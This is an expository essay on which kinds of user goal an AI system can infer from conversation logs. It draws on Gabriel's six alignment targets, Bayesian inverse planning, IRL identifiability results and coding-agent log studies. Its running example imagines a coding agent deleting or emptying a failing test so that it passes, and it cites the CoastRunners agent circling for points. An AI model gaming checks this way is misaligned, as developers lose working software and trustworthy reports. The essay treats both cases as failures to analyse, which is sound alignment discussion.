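# Which Kinds of User Goal an AI System Can Infer from Conversation Logs

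## Six kinds of goal and what a conversation log records

Goal inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what they say and do. AI assistants depend on it because requests are short and leave most things out. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email, or asks a coding agent (an AI system that reads, edits and runs code for a developer) to repair a program, trusts the system to fill in the rest. The system gets much of the information it needs from the conversation log, which is the stored record of the user's messages, the system's replies and, for agents, the actions taken in the session. Some systems also keep a user model, a description of the person that they build from past sessions.

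How well an AI system can infer what a user wants from conversation logs depends on what "wants" means. A person may type one instruction, have a different result in mind, and be better served by something else. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences (or desires), interests and values. Gabriel, a political theorist at DeepMind, mainly asked which of these a system ought to serve. The list is just as useful for asking which of them a system can infer, and several of his objections apply to both questions.

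### One request, six goals

Suppose a developer is about to release a new version of a program, but one automated test, a small piece of code that checks whether the program behaves as it should, keeps failing. She tells a coding agent to "make the failing test pass". The agent could delete the test, which would satisfy a crude reading of her instruction because the next run would report no failures. It could also empty the test so that it checks nothing, and the test would then literally pass every time. Here is what each goal would require of the agent.

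| Goal | What the system acts on | In the failing-test case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the user explicitly tells it to do | Get a test run with no failures; deleting the test will do |
| Intention | What the user means to bring about | Fix the bug that the test caught |
| Preference (revealed) | What the user's choices and other behaviour show that they favour | Fix it with a small edit, because she tends to keep small edits and throw out large ones |
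| Desire (informed preference) | What the user would want if rational and informed | Explain the fault as well, because on reflection she would want to understand it |
| Interest | What is good for the user, whether or not they want it | Leave her some of the debugging, so that she keeps the skill |
| Value | What ought to be done, as an individual or a society defines it | Don't let her colleagues believe that broken software works |

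*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 studies and proposes a two-way form of alignment in which people also adapt to AI systems. It lists the same six goals in a table, with a limitation beside each. The limitations come almost word for word from Gabriel, so the two papers amount to one argument about the goals, and Gabriel gives the reasoning for it.

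He objects that a system can take instructions too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his wish was granted exactly as he had worded it. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score circled indefinitely, scoring well without ever finishing the race. Broad aims are hard to spell out in full, so a system ends up pursuing a stand-in, such as "no failing tests" for "working software". Even a nearly right stand-in can have disastrous results when a system optimises it hard.

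Serving intentions would close that gap, although Gabriel thinks that grasping them may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. He objects that the intention itself may be irrational, misinformed or harmful. He also borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that intentions belong to partial plans, which people fill in as they go, so a fast-working agent will reach choices that the user's intention doesn't cover. For example, if the bug turns out to be in a library that other teams use, the developer may not have formed any intention about whether the agent should change it, and the agent would then have none to infer.

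A system can observe behaviour directly and infer revealed preferences from it, but many different goals would make the same behaviour the best choice, a problem the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. Behaviour also covers only the situations that people actually meet, which leaves out most emergencies. Gabriel adds moral objections: people prefer things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and those with few opportunities learn to want less. He sees no clear reason to give such preferences authority over what a system does.

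Informed preferences, or desires, are meant to exclude errors that come from ignorance and bad reasoning. To find them, someone must apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe, and Gabriel concedes that the approach is then "no longer strictly empiricist". I think this is the fundamental objection to inferring such desires from a log, because what the developer would want with full information is hypothetical, so no log contains it. Full information also doesn't guarantee decent aims. On David Hume's view, a rational, well-informed person can still want something destructive. Other philosophers reply that reason also rules out worthless ends, such as giving up one's health and relationships to count blades of grass, but they disagree about which ends it supports.

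Gabriel has more sympathy for interests. People disagree less about what makes a life go well (health, security, education, relationships) than about what rationality demands, and researchers can collect data on it. But I'm not entitled to something just because it's good for me. Stealing may be in my interest, and it might be in the developer's interest to keep quiet about the bug until after her pay review. A system that serves interests therefore also needs a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's and for deciding whose interests count.

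That leads him to values, or more exactly to principles that let the user direct the system within limits that protect everyone else. It is still difficult to settle which values to use and who chooses them. He adds that a system could only ever align with people's *beliefs* about value. This helps inference a little, since people voice their beliefs. The word "value" also has a second use, separate from his. In psychology, a personal value is a broad aim that guides someone's life, such as security or achievement. A moral value is a standard of what people ought to do. The developer's ambition is a personal value, and her view that nobody should mislead colleagues is a moral one.

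### Why the mix-up matters

Researchers often use these words interchangeably. Shen and colleagues found this across the literature, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the common understanding of alignment as acting on "human preferences, values, or intentions". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a narrower criticism, that research on value alignment rarely defines values. The habit is old. Gabriel compares three well-known statements of the aim of alignment, one about what we "really desire", one about human values and one about the user's intentions, and points out that they name different things.

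The confusion causes a problem in how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, object that this treats a deep moral commitment the same as a superficial preference. A comparison doesn't record why the person chose an answer, how strongly they felt, or whether they were thinking of their own taste or the public good. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and training then combined their judgements into a single reward.

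It is easy to make the same mistake when inferring goals from logs. When a developer accepts an edit, a system might record this as her intention, preference or value, depending on which word its designers happen to use. People can then mistake good results on one kind of goal for evidence that the system can infer another. For example, a system may reliably work out which bug she wants fixed without knowing what she thinks she owes her colleagues.

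### What a log holds and what it leaves out

Coding sessions produce unusually full logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 of them from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their records. The logs contain the users' prompts, the agents' replies, and the agents' tool calls (file edits, shell commands, searches) with their results. More than 6,600 sessions also include the agent's reasoning traces, but the logs don't record the user's reasoning.

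The most useful part for inferring goals is pushback, meaning a user's visible correction, complaint or rejection. Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into corrections, where the user supplies missing information or redirects the work; rejections, where the user refuses or undoes it; and reports that the result is broken. They count interruptions separately. In one session, a user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and resent the original request word for word. The repetition is good evidence that the user's request hadn't changed and that the fault lay in how the agent had acted on it.

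A single message is usually a poor guide to a user's goal. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 74,998 developer messages from 11,579 sessions and found that developers seldom specify a whole task at the start. They refine it turn by turn as they see the responses, and they sometimes open a new chat to clear the context and continue the same task. The evidence for one goal may therefore be spread across many messages or several logs. For example, twenty earlier messages about a rounding error in customers' invoices would change how we interpret "Make the failing test pass."

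Some evidence of what users want never enters the log. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions but could not cover users' private thoughts, silent rejection of output or direct edits to the code. A developer tends to tell an agent when it ignores an explicit rule, but she may just fix a small coding slip herself, so the log overstates some kinds of dissatisfaction relative to others. Even when the conversation made a failure plain, Tang and colleagues could not determine its cause in 26.85% of episodes, often because the answer depended on the state of the project, which the conversation didn't show. Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution. Users report failures more readily than they confirm successes, so when a session simply stops, the user may have been satisfied or may have given up.

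Baumann and colleagues describe other gaps in their data. A developer who abandons all of the agent's work doesn't save the session record, so some of the worst sessions are probably missing. Time spent reading the output or planning the next instruction isn't recorded in the prompts. The dataset also excludes images that users attach, although one of its examples of a failure report involves a screenshot.

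The same researchers had to match the conversations against commits, the saved versions of a project, to learn what became of the agents' code. By their September 2026 count, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into commits, and most of the rest was code that the developer chose not to keep. A chat log alone would miss many of those choices. But commits don't record whether the bug came back a month later or whether the developer can still debug without help, and her interests consist mostly of consequences like these.

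Tang and colleagues studied only instructions and intentions, reasoning that chat logs cannot reliably support judgements about preferences, desires, interests or values. They did not test those four kinds of goal, so their claim is only a reasonable starting suspicion.

### When a goal counts as inferable

Users can state any of the six kinds of goal outright. If the developer adds, "I don't want the team thinking this works when it doesn't," that moral value is far easier to identify than the unstated intention behind a terse order. The ranking from visible instructions down to hidden values therefore holds, roughly, only for goals that users leave unstated.

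A stated goal can still be hard to interpret. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 survey answers in which people from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views included. Two people who labelled the values in the same sample of answers reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The survey asked people directly what they wanted, while users in the middle of a task have little reason to explain their principles.

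Whether a log supports an inference, then, depends on more than the kind of goal. Three tests make the judgement more definite:

- The goal leaves evidence in the log, in the user's words or in their behaviour.
- The evidence favours this goal over the rivals that might also explain it. This is the problem of identifiability, and it has formal limits.
- There is an independent check, meaning evidence from outside the inference, such as the user's own report, against which to score it.

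The log contains evidence of the developer's intention. After the agent deletes the test, she writes, "No, put it back and fix the bug." This rules out the literal reading of her request, and anyone who doubts it can ask her. The evidence that she prefers small edits is weaker. She rejects a large patch, but the release is tomorrow, and most developers would avoid a large change the day before a release. Her rejection could reflect a standing preference or ordinary caution. Seeing her choose between a large and a small patch when no release is near would help distinguish the two.

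A question such as "why did it fail?" might show that she wants to understand the fault, though she may only need a sentence for the release notes. Checking by asking her is also awkward, because she would answer as she is now and not as a better-informed version of herself. The log may contain no evidence of her interest in keeping the skill, and a proper check would be to give her a debugging task without the agent some months later.

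People who read the same log can agree about a user's goal and still be wrong. In their study of agent failures, Tang and colleagues used a language model to extract episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of them, and the researchers estimated from their verdicts that 93% were genuine. This is good evidence that the extraction was faithful to the conversations, but the experts didn't ask the developers what they had wanted. That hardly matters for an instruction, since the words are in the log, but it matters for goals that depend heavily on what the developer was thinking.

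### Inferring a goal and serving it

None of these tests settles what a system should do with a goal once it has found one. Gabriel argues from the distinction between facts and values that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he gave the example of the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people online how a self-driving car should choose between victims. As he recalled it, participants in many parts of the world put the lives of the affluent above those of the poor. A system could infer that belief accurately and still be wrong to act on it.

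*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar position from statistics, warning that fitting AI systems to observed preferences may build in people's biases and limitations. *Constructive Alignment* adds that interaction partly creates the preferences it reveals. For example, an agent that always sends large patches may get a developer used to accepting them. The agent can then correctly infer from her log that she prefers large patches, but it will have helped create that preference.

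So the agent might correctly judge that the developer only wants a clean test run to show her manager and doesn't care about the bug, but that doesn't oblige it to delete the test. Her interest in keeping her skill might also deserve some weight, even though her messages contain no sign of it. The agent would then have to ask her or rely on general knowledge about what is good for developers, and it would be wrong to present her answer or that knowledge as something it had read in the log.

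## Why the same behaviour fits more than one goal

When a log fits more than one goal, as with the large patch rejected just before a release, a system has to weigh the rival explanations. Sometimes no amount of further logging will show which one is right. The reasons are mostly mathematical, and the mathematics also shows what kind of extra evidence or assumption would help.

### Goal inference as Bayes' rule

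Bayes' rule is the standard way to reason from behaviour back to a goal:

P(goal | log) = P(log | goal) × P(goal) / P(log)

P(goal), the prior, is how probable the goal was before the system saw the log. P(log | goal), the likelihood, is how probable this log would be if the user had that goal, so it depends on a model of how people with the goal behave. P(log) is the same for every goal and only scales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

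Suppose nine in ten developers who type "make the failing test pass" want the bug fixed, and the tenth only wants a clean test run. One of these developers then asks why the test failed. If 40% of those who want a fix would ask that, compared with 10% of those who want a clean run, her question raises the odds that she wants a fix from 9:1 to 36:1, or about 97%. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If both goals had been equally likely at the start, the same question would have raised the probability that she wants a fix to only 80%.

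Cognitive scientists call this approach Bayesian inverse planning. *AutoToM* (2025) explains that the system starts with a model of how goals and beliefs produce actions, then works backwards from the actions to the goals and beliefs. Beliefs make this harder because a different belief can explain an action as well as a different goal can. If the developer accepts a patch that deletes the test, she may not care about the test, or she may not have noticed that it's gone. The approach also takes a lot of computation. *MindZero* (2026) points out that the list of possible goals is endless, and that for each one the system must plan forward to work out what a person with that goal would have done.

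### Eight short answers in ten

People don't always pick what is better for them, so a model of their behaviour has to allow for lapses. The usual model gives the probability that someone picks option A over option B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much better A is for the user and β is how reliably she chooses what is better. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the better option almost every time. If Δ and β are both 1, she picks A 73% of the time.

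Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the formula to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1973 work. In the economists' version, the person always takes the option that is best all things considered, but her choices look random because the observer can't see some of her reasons. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula but more often treat the randomness as part of the choice itself, so an odd choice is a lapse rather than a sign of a hidden reason.

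Suppose that a coding agent offers a short answer and a full explanation after each fix, and the user picks the short answer 8 times in 10. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives exp(−βΔ) = 0.25, so βΔ = ln 4, or about 1.39. The system can infer only the product βΔ from these choices, not β or Δ separately. Three very different users, here called Ana, Ben and Carla, would all pick the short answer at this rate.

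| User | β | Δ | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1.39 | Clearly prefers short answers and chooses fairly reliably |
| Ben | 2 | 0.69 | Mildly prefers short answers and chooses more reliably |
| Carla | −1 | −1.39 | Values the explanation more but systematically chooses against it |

Ana, Ben and Carla would each pick exactly eight short answers in ten with the same probability, about 30%, so under Bayes' rule a system that began by giving Carla a 5% chance still gives her 5% afterwards. More choices of the same kind would improve the estimate of the product, but Ana, Ben and Carla would still fit the data equally well. After ten choices, the user's long-run rate of picking short answers could plausibly lie anywhere from 49% to 94%, and after a thousand with the same split it would lie between about 77% and 82%.

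The difference between Ana and Ben often doesn't matter, since both are better off with the short answer. It matters when the short answer has a drawback. If it had to leave out a warning worth 1 on the same scale, Ana would still be better off with it and Ben wouldn't. A system can partly solve this by comparing one user's choices with each other. Someone who takes short answers 8 times in 10 and small patches 16 times in 17 has products of 1.39 and 2.77, so patch size matters to her twice as much as answer length, if she is equally reliable about both. Mistaking Carla for Ana is more serious, because the system will keep giving Carla the thing she values less.

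### Many rewards for one behaviour

A long series of decisions can also fit more than one goal. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a score for each action in each situation, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes every reward function that would make a given behaviour the best possible. One of these gives every action a reward of zero, which makes all behaviours equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen function reflects what the person cares about.

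Some of the ambiguity is about which steps bring the reward. One developer may value each test she writes, while another values only a reliable release and writes tests to get it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that covers cases like this. A designer can move reward between earlier and later steps, in a particular way, without changing the behaviour, so no amount of data on that behaviour can reveal where the reward belongs. The two developers might still behave differently if circumstances changed, for example if a new tool made releases reliable without tests.

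A user who always chooses the option she prefers reveals less about her preferences than one who sometimes slips. If she takes the short answer every time, Δ could be any positive number, whereas occasional lapses would show how strong the preference is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a similar result for people who are still learning what works for them. If the observer assumes only that the learner's mistakes become negligible on average over time, it can recover her favourite action in each situation but not how she ranks the rest. With the noisy-choice formula, it can bound the error in the whole reward function. However, the paper acknowledges that the formula describes people poorly, because it requires them to know exactly how much each option is worth even when they choose badly.

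If the formula does hold, *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching someone pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about later rewards. This result assumes the observer already knows how the person chooses, which is in doubt for Carla.

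### When nobody knows how rational the person is

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people act rationally. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of her biases. Even if an observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, any reward function would still fit, because some planner would turn it into exactly that behaviour.

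When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate both the reward (what the person wants) and the planner (how she acts on it), and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any. The person might want nothing and just happen to act this way, she might be perfectly rational and value exactly what she does, including making typing errors, or she might get everything wrong and want the opposite of what she does. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A believable explanation is longer because it also has to describe her biases, including details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

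The paper acknowledges a weak point in its argument. It proves that the absurd explanations are short in any "reasonable" programming language, but only conjectures that the believable one is longer. The comparison between Ana and Carla doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible account of a person gives another account of about the same length that predicts the same behaviour. Carla is Ana with both reversed, so a preference for simple explanations gives no reason to favour Ana.

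A poker hand shows how the same action can fit opposite goals. Alice has strong cards, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and think, based on her cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. Watching Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would help an observer tell these goals apart, but only if the observer already assumes a good deal about how people act on what they know.

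*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a bias in how people perceive results. Suppose a user fails to notice one in five of the times that an answer helped her. If full explanations help 75% of the time and short answers 90%, she will learn as though the figures were 60% and 72%. A user who noticed every success, but for whom the true figures were 60% and 72%, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. In simulations of this kind of bias, two standard classifiers and the best possible statistical rule did no better than chance at telling biased users from unbiased ones by their actions. An observer who could also see the true results did tell them apart. This helps with coding sessions, whose logs often record whether the tests passed, but a log rarely records whether an explanation helped.

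### Predicting behaviour is easier than explaining it

A system can predict the user's next choice without distinguishing Ana from Carla. If it always guesses "short answer", it will be right 80% of the time. Preference benchmarks based on such guesses would give the same score to a system that had inferred Carla's goal correctly and to one that had got it wrong.

The goal matters when a system has to act on it or when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data could hardly show what a tax cut would do. Economists therefore estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to work out how buyers would respond to a cut.

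Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that designers of algorithms routinely confuse predicting behaviour with inferring the mental state behind it. They imagine a smart pantry that learns what you eat and restocks it. You have a weakness for Doritos, which you used to control by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that you finish whatever is there and orders larger ones. Its predictions are excellent, but you end up eating far more Doritos than you want to. Kleinberg et al. call a task an inversion problem when its goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record, so someone has to work backwards from behaviour to find it. Sonar operators similarly work backwards from echo times to distances. They can do this because physics describes how sound travels through water, and collecting more echo times would not replace the physics.

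Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of Facebook which found that the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although users said on reflection that they valued those posts equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, showed no such pattern. Time pressure also appeared to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment. The likely explanation is that the feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks. A user who accepts short answers between meetings may be choosing just as automatically.

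### Shared assumptions

Goal inference is still possible despite this. But according to *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), if two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, a procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, and more of the same records won't help. Reliable statements of preference, interventions, or good grounds for ruling out one world can show which world is the real one.

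People routinely rule out strange explanations. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes the ability to see the mental states behind other people's behaviour as one of the most remarkable human capacities. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to humans too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them. With a suitable assumption, inference can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%. It is safe to assume that most drivers choose fairly good routes, but less safe to assume that people who skip explanations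 are choosing well.

Language models learn from text in which people constantly explain one another's behaviour, so they may have acquired some of the shared assumptions, but the evidence is indirect and mixed. *SimpleToM* (2024) tested whether models could tell what a character in a short story was aware of, and several fairly small models were correct about 88% of the time. Even much larger models, including GPT-5 in a later version of the results, did at least 30% worse at predicting what the character would do next. This is a serious weakness for goal inference, because the likelihood in Bayes' rule is a prediction of behaviour from a mental state. However, the newest models may do better, and the test covered characters' knowledge rather than their goals.

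People also differ in the assumptions they use to explain behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A model that has learned one group's assumptions could misinterpret the behaviour of people in another group and still sound sensible.

### Evidence that can tell the users apart

The most direct evidence is a stated reason. "Just the fix, I have a demo in ten minutes" suggests that the short answer suits this user today, but it is weak evidence about other days. "I ought to learn how this works, but I never do" makes it much more likely that the user is like Carla. Such remarks help only if people know their own reasons and report them honestly. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior Latticing* that users often struggle to put their motivations into words even when asked.

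Varied contexts help in a different way. Suppose the user takes the short answer 8 times in 10 when she is busy but only 3 times in 10 on a free afternoon, so that the product βΔ falls from 1.39 to −0.85. If she chooses equally well on both occasions, short answers are better for her only when time is short. Or explanations may always be better for her, and pressure makes her choose badly. To tell which is true, the system must assume that one of the occasions shows her best judgement, and the free afternoon is the natural candidate. It must also assume that the answers were comparable on both occasions. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* observes that people adapt to a system according to how they think it works, so she may have learned to avoid explanations because this agent pads them.

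The system can test a user's reliability directly by looking at choices with an obvious right answer. If she consistently rejects edits that break her program, β is positive for that kind of choice, and she doesn't get everything backwards. To rule Carla out, though, the system has to assume that the same reliability carries over to explanations. That assumption could be wrong, because people can be careful about broken code but careless about their own learning.

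Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing quick behaviour with more deliberate behaviour. In a coding session, a user who accepts short answers but keeps coming back to ask how the fix works would look more like Carla. This comparison requires some psychological theory about which actions are deliberate, and they admit that precise theories of this kind are mostly lacking. They also suggest surveying a small sample of users and applying the results to similar people, which assumes that users who look alike in the data want similar things and that their wants are stable. They don't expect perfect accuracy. A system that allows for both possible explanations of the Doritos, without determining which is right, can already avoid ordering the larger bag.

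Another common remedy is to ask the user a clarifying question. The answer is useful if the system should follow the user's considered view and the question hasn't influenced the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

Lastly, a system could change what the user experiences and watch how she reacts. Biechy and colleagues simulated this for confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the surer they are of a choice. They made one option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users soon gave it up, while biased ones stuck with it, and 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two groups almost completely. Biechy and colleagues think that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that designers should never be allowed to fake results. The method also works only if the designer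 has guessed the right kind of bias. It would not help with the user who misses one success in five, because she notices failures as well as anyone.

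## Instructions and intentions in a conversation

Users state their instructions explicitly, but a system still has to separate them from the rest of the conversation and work out which ones apply. Suppose the developer with the failing test sends these messages over half an hour.

| Message | Kind | Status at the end |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you make the failing test pass?" | Command | Open |
| "Don't change any public functions." | Constraint | Applies until the task is done |
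| "Use the decimal library for prices." | Constraint | No longer applies, because of the next message |
| "Actually, don't add any libraries." | Constraint | Applies until the task is done |
| "Only run the invoice tests for now." | Constraint | Unclear, since she didn't say how long "for now" lasts |

### Extracting the instructions

Commands tell the agent what to do, and constraints limit how it may do it. Grammar is a poor guide to either. "Can you make the failing test pass?" is literally a question about the agent's abilities, but the user who asks it wants the agent to fix the problem.

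The log also contains commands that the user never gave. She might paste in an error message that ends "delete the cache and try again", or the agent might open a file containing instructions for somebody else. OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Under the 2024 version, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models should by default treat commands inside quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a tool output can sometimes carry implicit authority if that fits the user's intent, according to its *Model Release Notes*. For example, if a user asks the agent to set up a project and the README lists the setup commands, she presumably wants the agent to run them. So a system may need to know something about a user's intention to decide which commands are her instructions.

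The agent has to keep its list of the user's instructions up to date. A new message can add an instruction, cancel one or make an exception, and the wording doesn't always show which. "Actually" is a fairly clear sign of a cancellation. But if a user has asked for short answers and later says "explain this function properly", she probably wants one long answer and then short ones again. An agent that always treated the newest message as replacing earlier instructions would write long answers for the rest of the session.

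When instructions conflict, the system needs a rule for which one to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks them by authority, from highest to lowest, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root covers the parts of the spec that nobody can override, and Guideline covers defaults that any other instruction can override. "Developer" in this ranking means whoever builds a product on the model, so the developer in the example counts as a user. The ranking doesn't help when the same person has given both instructions. If the only way to fix the bug is to change a public function, her command conflicts with her own constraint, and the agent should tell her so instead of choosing for her.

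Even an agent that extracted the user's instructions perfectly could make the test pass by deleting its contents, without breaking any of her constraints. To rule this out, the agent has to work out what she is trying to achieve.

### From the words to a plan

Dialogue researchers were building programs to infer speakers' goals in the late 1970s. In 1980, James Allen and Raymond Perrault published an influential account that treated an utterance as a step in the speaker's plan, so that understanding it meant working out the rest of the plan. In their main example, a program acted as a railway station clerk and chose between two goals a person might have, boarding a train or meeting one. Someone asks, "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" A train to Windsor is leaving, so the speaker probably wants to board it. They need to know the gate to do that, so the program gives them the gate number, although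 they didn't mention a gate.

Perrault and Allen also noticed that context can make the literal meaning of a question the intended one. A parent leaving a child at the station who asks, "Do you know when the train leaves?" may only want to hear "yes".

The station program had just two plans to choose from. People ask a language model for almost anything, so it has to come up with the possible aims itself before it can weigh them. For "make the failing test pass", a reasonable list would be:

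- The program has a bug, and she wants the agent to fix it.
- She changed the program on purpose and the test is now out of date, so she wants the agent to update the test.
- She needs a clean run for today's release and will look into the cause later.

Suppose that, from the wording alone, the agent assigns a probability of 70% to the user having a bug, 20% to an out-of-date test and 10% to the user only wanting a clean run. It then finds a message from an hour earlier: "I've changed the invoice totals to leave out tax." Someone with an out-of-date test might be twelve times as likely to have written this as someone with a bug, and someone who only wants a clean run might be twice as likely. Bayes' rule then gives 21% for the bug, 73% for the out-of-date test and 6% for the clean run.

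The agent can now act, ask or restate the request. If it updates the test straight away, it has a 27% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would lose the developer ten minutes, guessing loses her 2.7 minutes on average, so asking a question that takes her one minute to answer would save time. If she would spot the mistake at once and undo it in two minutes, guessing loses her about half a minute on average, and the agent should update the test without asking. All these figures are invented, and ten minutes may be far too low, because a wrongly updated test could hide a real bug and customers might then receive wrong invoices.

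Restating the request is a compromise between asking the user to confirm it and proceeding without checking. The agent writes, "I'll update the test to expect totals without tax," and starts work. If it has misunderstood, the user can stop it, provided she reads the message.

### Keeping several aims open

GOOD, a system from a group at MIT, keeps a list of the user's possible goals and revises it as the user talks. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version. A language model role-plays a person with each goal on the list, and GOOD calculates how likely that person would be to say what the user just said. GOOD uses this probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so nobody has to write a theory of how people talk. For example, a person who wants cocoa is more likely to say "I'd like something sweet" than a person who wants noodles.

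Bayes' rule divides probability only among the listed aims, so the 73% for the out-of-date test holds only if one of the three listed aims is right. GOOD therefore adds an "unspecified" aim, for which the model role-plays a person with no stated goal. When a user asks for "something refreshing", this person would be more likely to say that than someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so GOOD proposes new aims.

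*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, a revised paper by Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), describes a system called GOOD that lets the user's aims change during the conversation. Someone shopping for a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and mention dairy only when asked about it. One form of GOOD ranks sets of aims by comparing them in pairs. A language model estimates which set is more likely given the dialogue, and the system adds two points to that set's wins and two to the other set's losses. If the model can't separate them, each set gets one point, counted as a win if both look likely and as a loss if both look unlikely. GOOD acts on the sets whose share of wins is high and reasonably certain, and it can ask the user about the others. This share isn't the probability that the user has those aims, because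 a poor guess can win every comparison if the other sets are worse.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was on the list, comparing answers in pairs always ranked it first, while asking a model directly for the most likely answer or for probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to write its own list of ten candidates, the pairwise method was right only 33% of the time, and the other methods ranged from 27% to 37%. Quiz questions are a weak measure of how well a system understands people, but the drop makes sense, because the agent can't rank the aim involving the out-of-date test first unless that aim is on its list.

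The researchers then tested the whole system on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. Language models played the users, following written profiles. In each area, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. This standard is generous because the researchers tried several versions. The gaps were larger for coding and the robot than for groceries, where many shopping carts would suit the same profile. GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, but this was expected, because the scoring penalised the other agents for not showing a list of goals.

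### Rewriting the conversation

A system can also turn the whole conversation into one short statement of what the user wants and work from that. Megagon's *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI Planning* calls this step intent rewriting and describes RECAP, a benchmark for testing it. In the developer's case, a good rewrite might be "Update the invoice test to expect totals without tax. Don't change public functions or add libraries." It leaves out the decimal library because she changed her mind about it.

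RECAP contains over 800 conversations with challenges such as users being vague, changing their minds or wanting several things at once. The researchers give a planner, the part of an agent that decides which steps to take, either the raw conversation or a rewritten version, and compare the resulting plans. Rewrites consistently led to better plans than the raw conversation. Basic summaries sometimes lost information, so prompts that preserved the relevant context worked better. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, improved the results further.

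Rewriting removes clutter, but it can also hide uncertainty. If the rewriter concludes that the developer wants a bug fixed, the planner receives no indication that the test might be out of date. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models made confident assumptions early in a conversation and failed to recover from them. A rewrite could preserve such a mistake for the rest of the task. Showing the rewrite to the user before the work starts would let her correct it, and one short statement is easier to check than half an hour of messages.

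### Knowing the task without knowing the aim

Much of the research on "user intent" in large logs is about the types of task people bring. Microsoft built a system for this called TnT-LLM, which uses language models to draw up a set of categories and then label each conversation. Microsoft ran it on conversations with the web version of Copilot, its AI assistant, after removing details that could identify users. The labels showed that people used Copilot for work such as writing, data analysis and programming, and generally for more complex tasks than they took to the Bing search engine.

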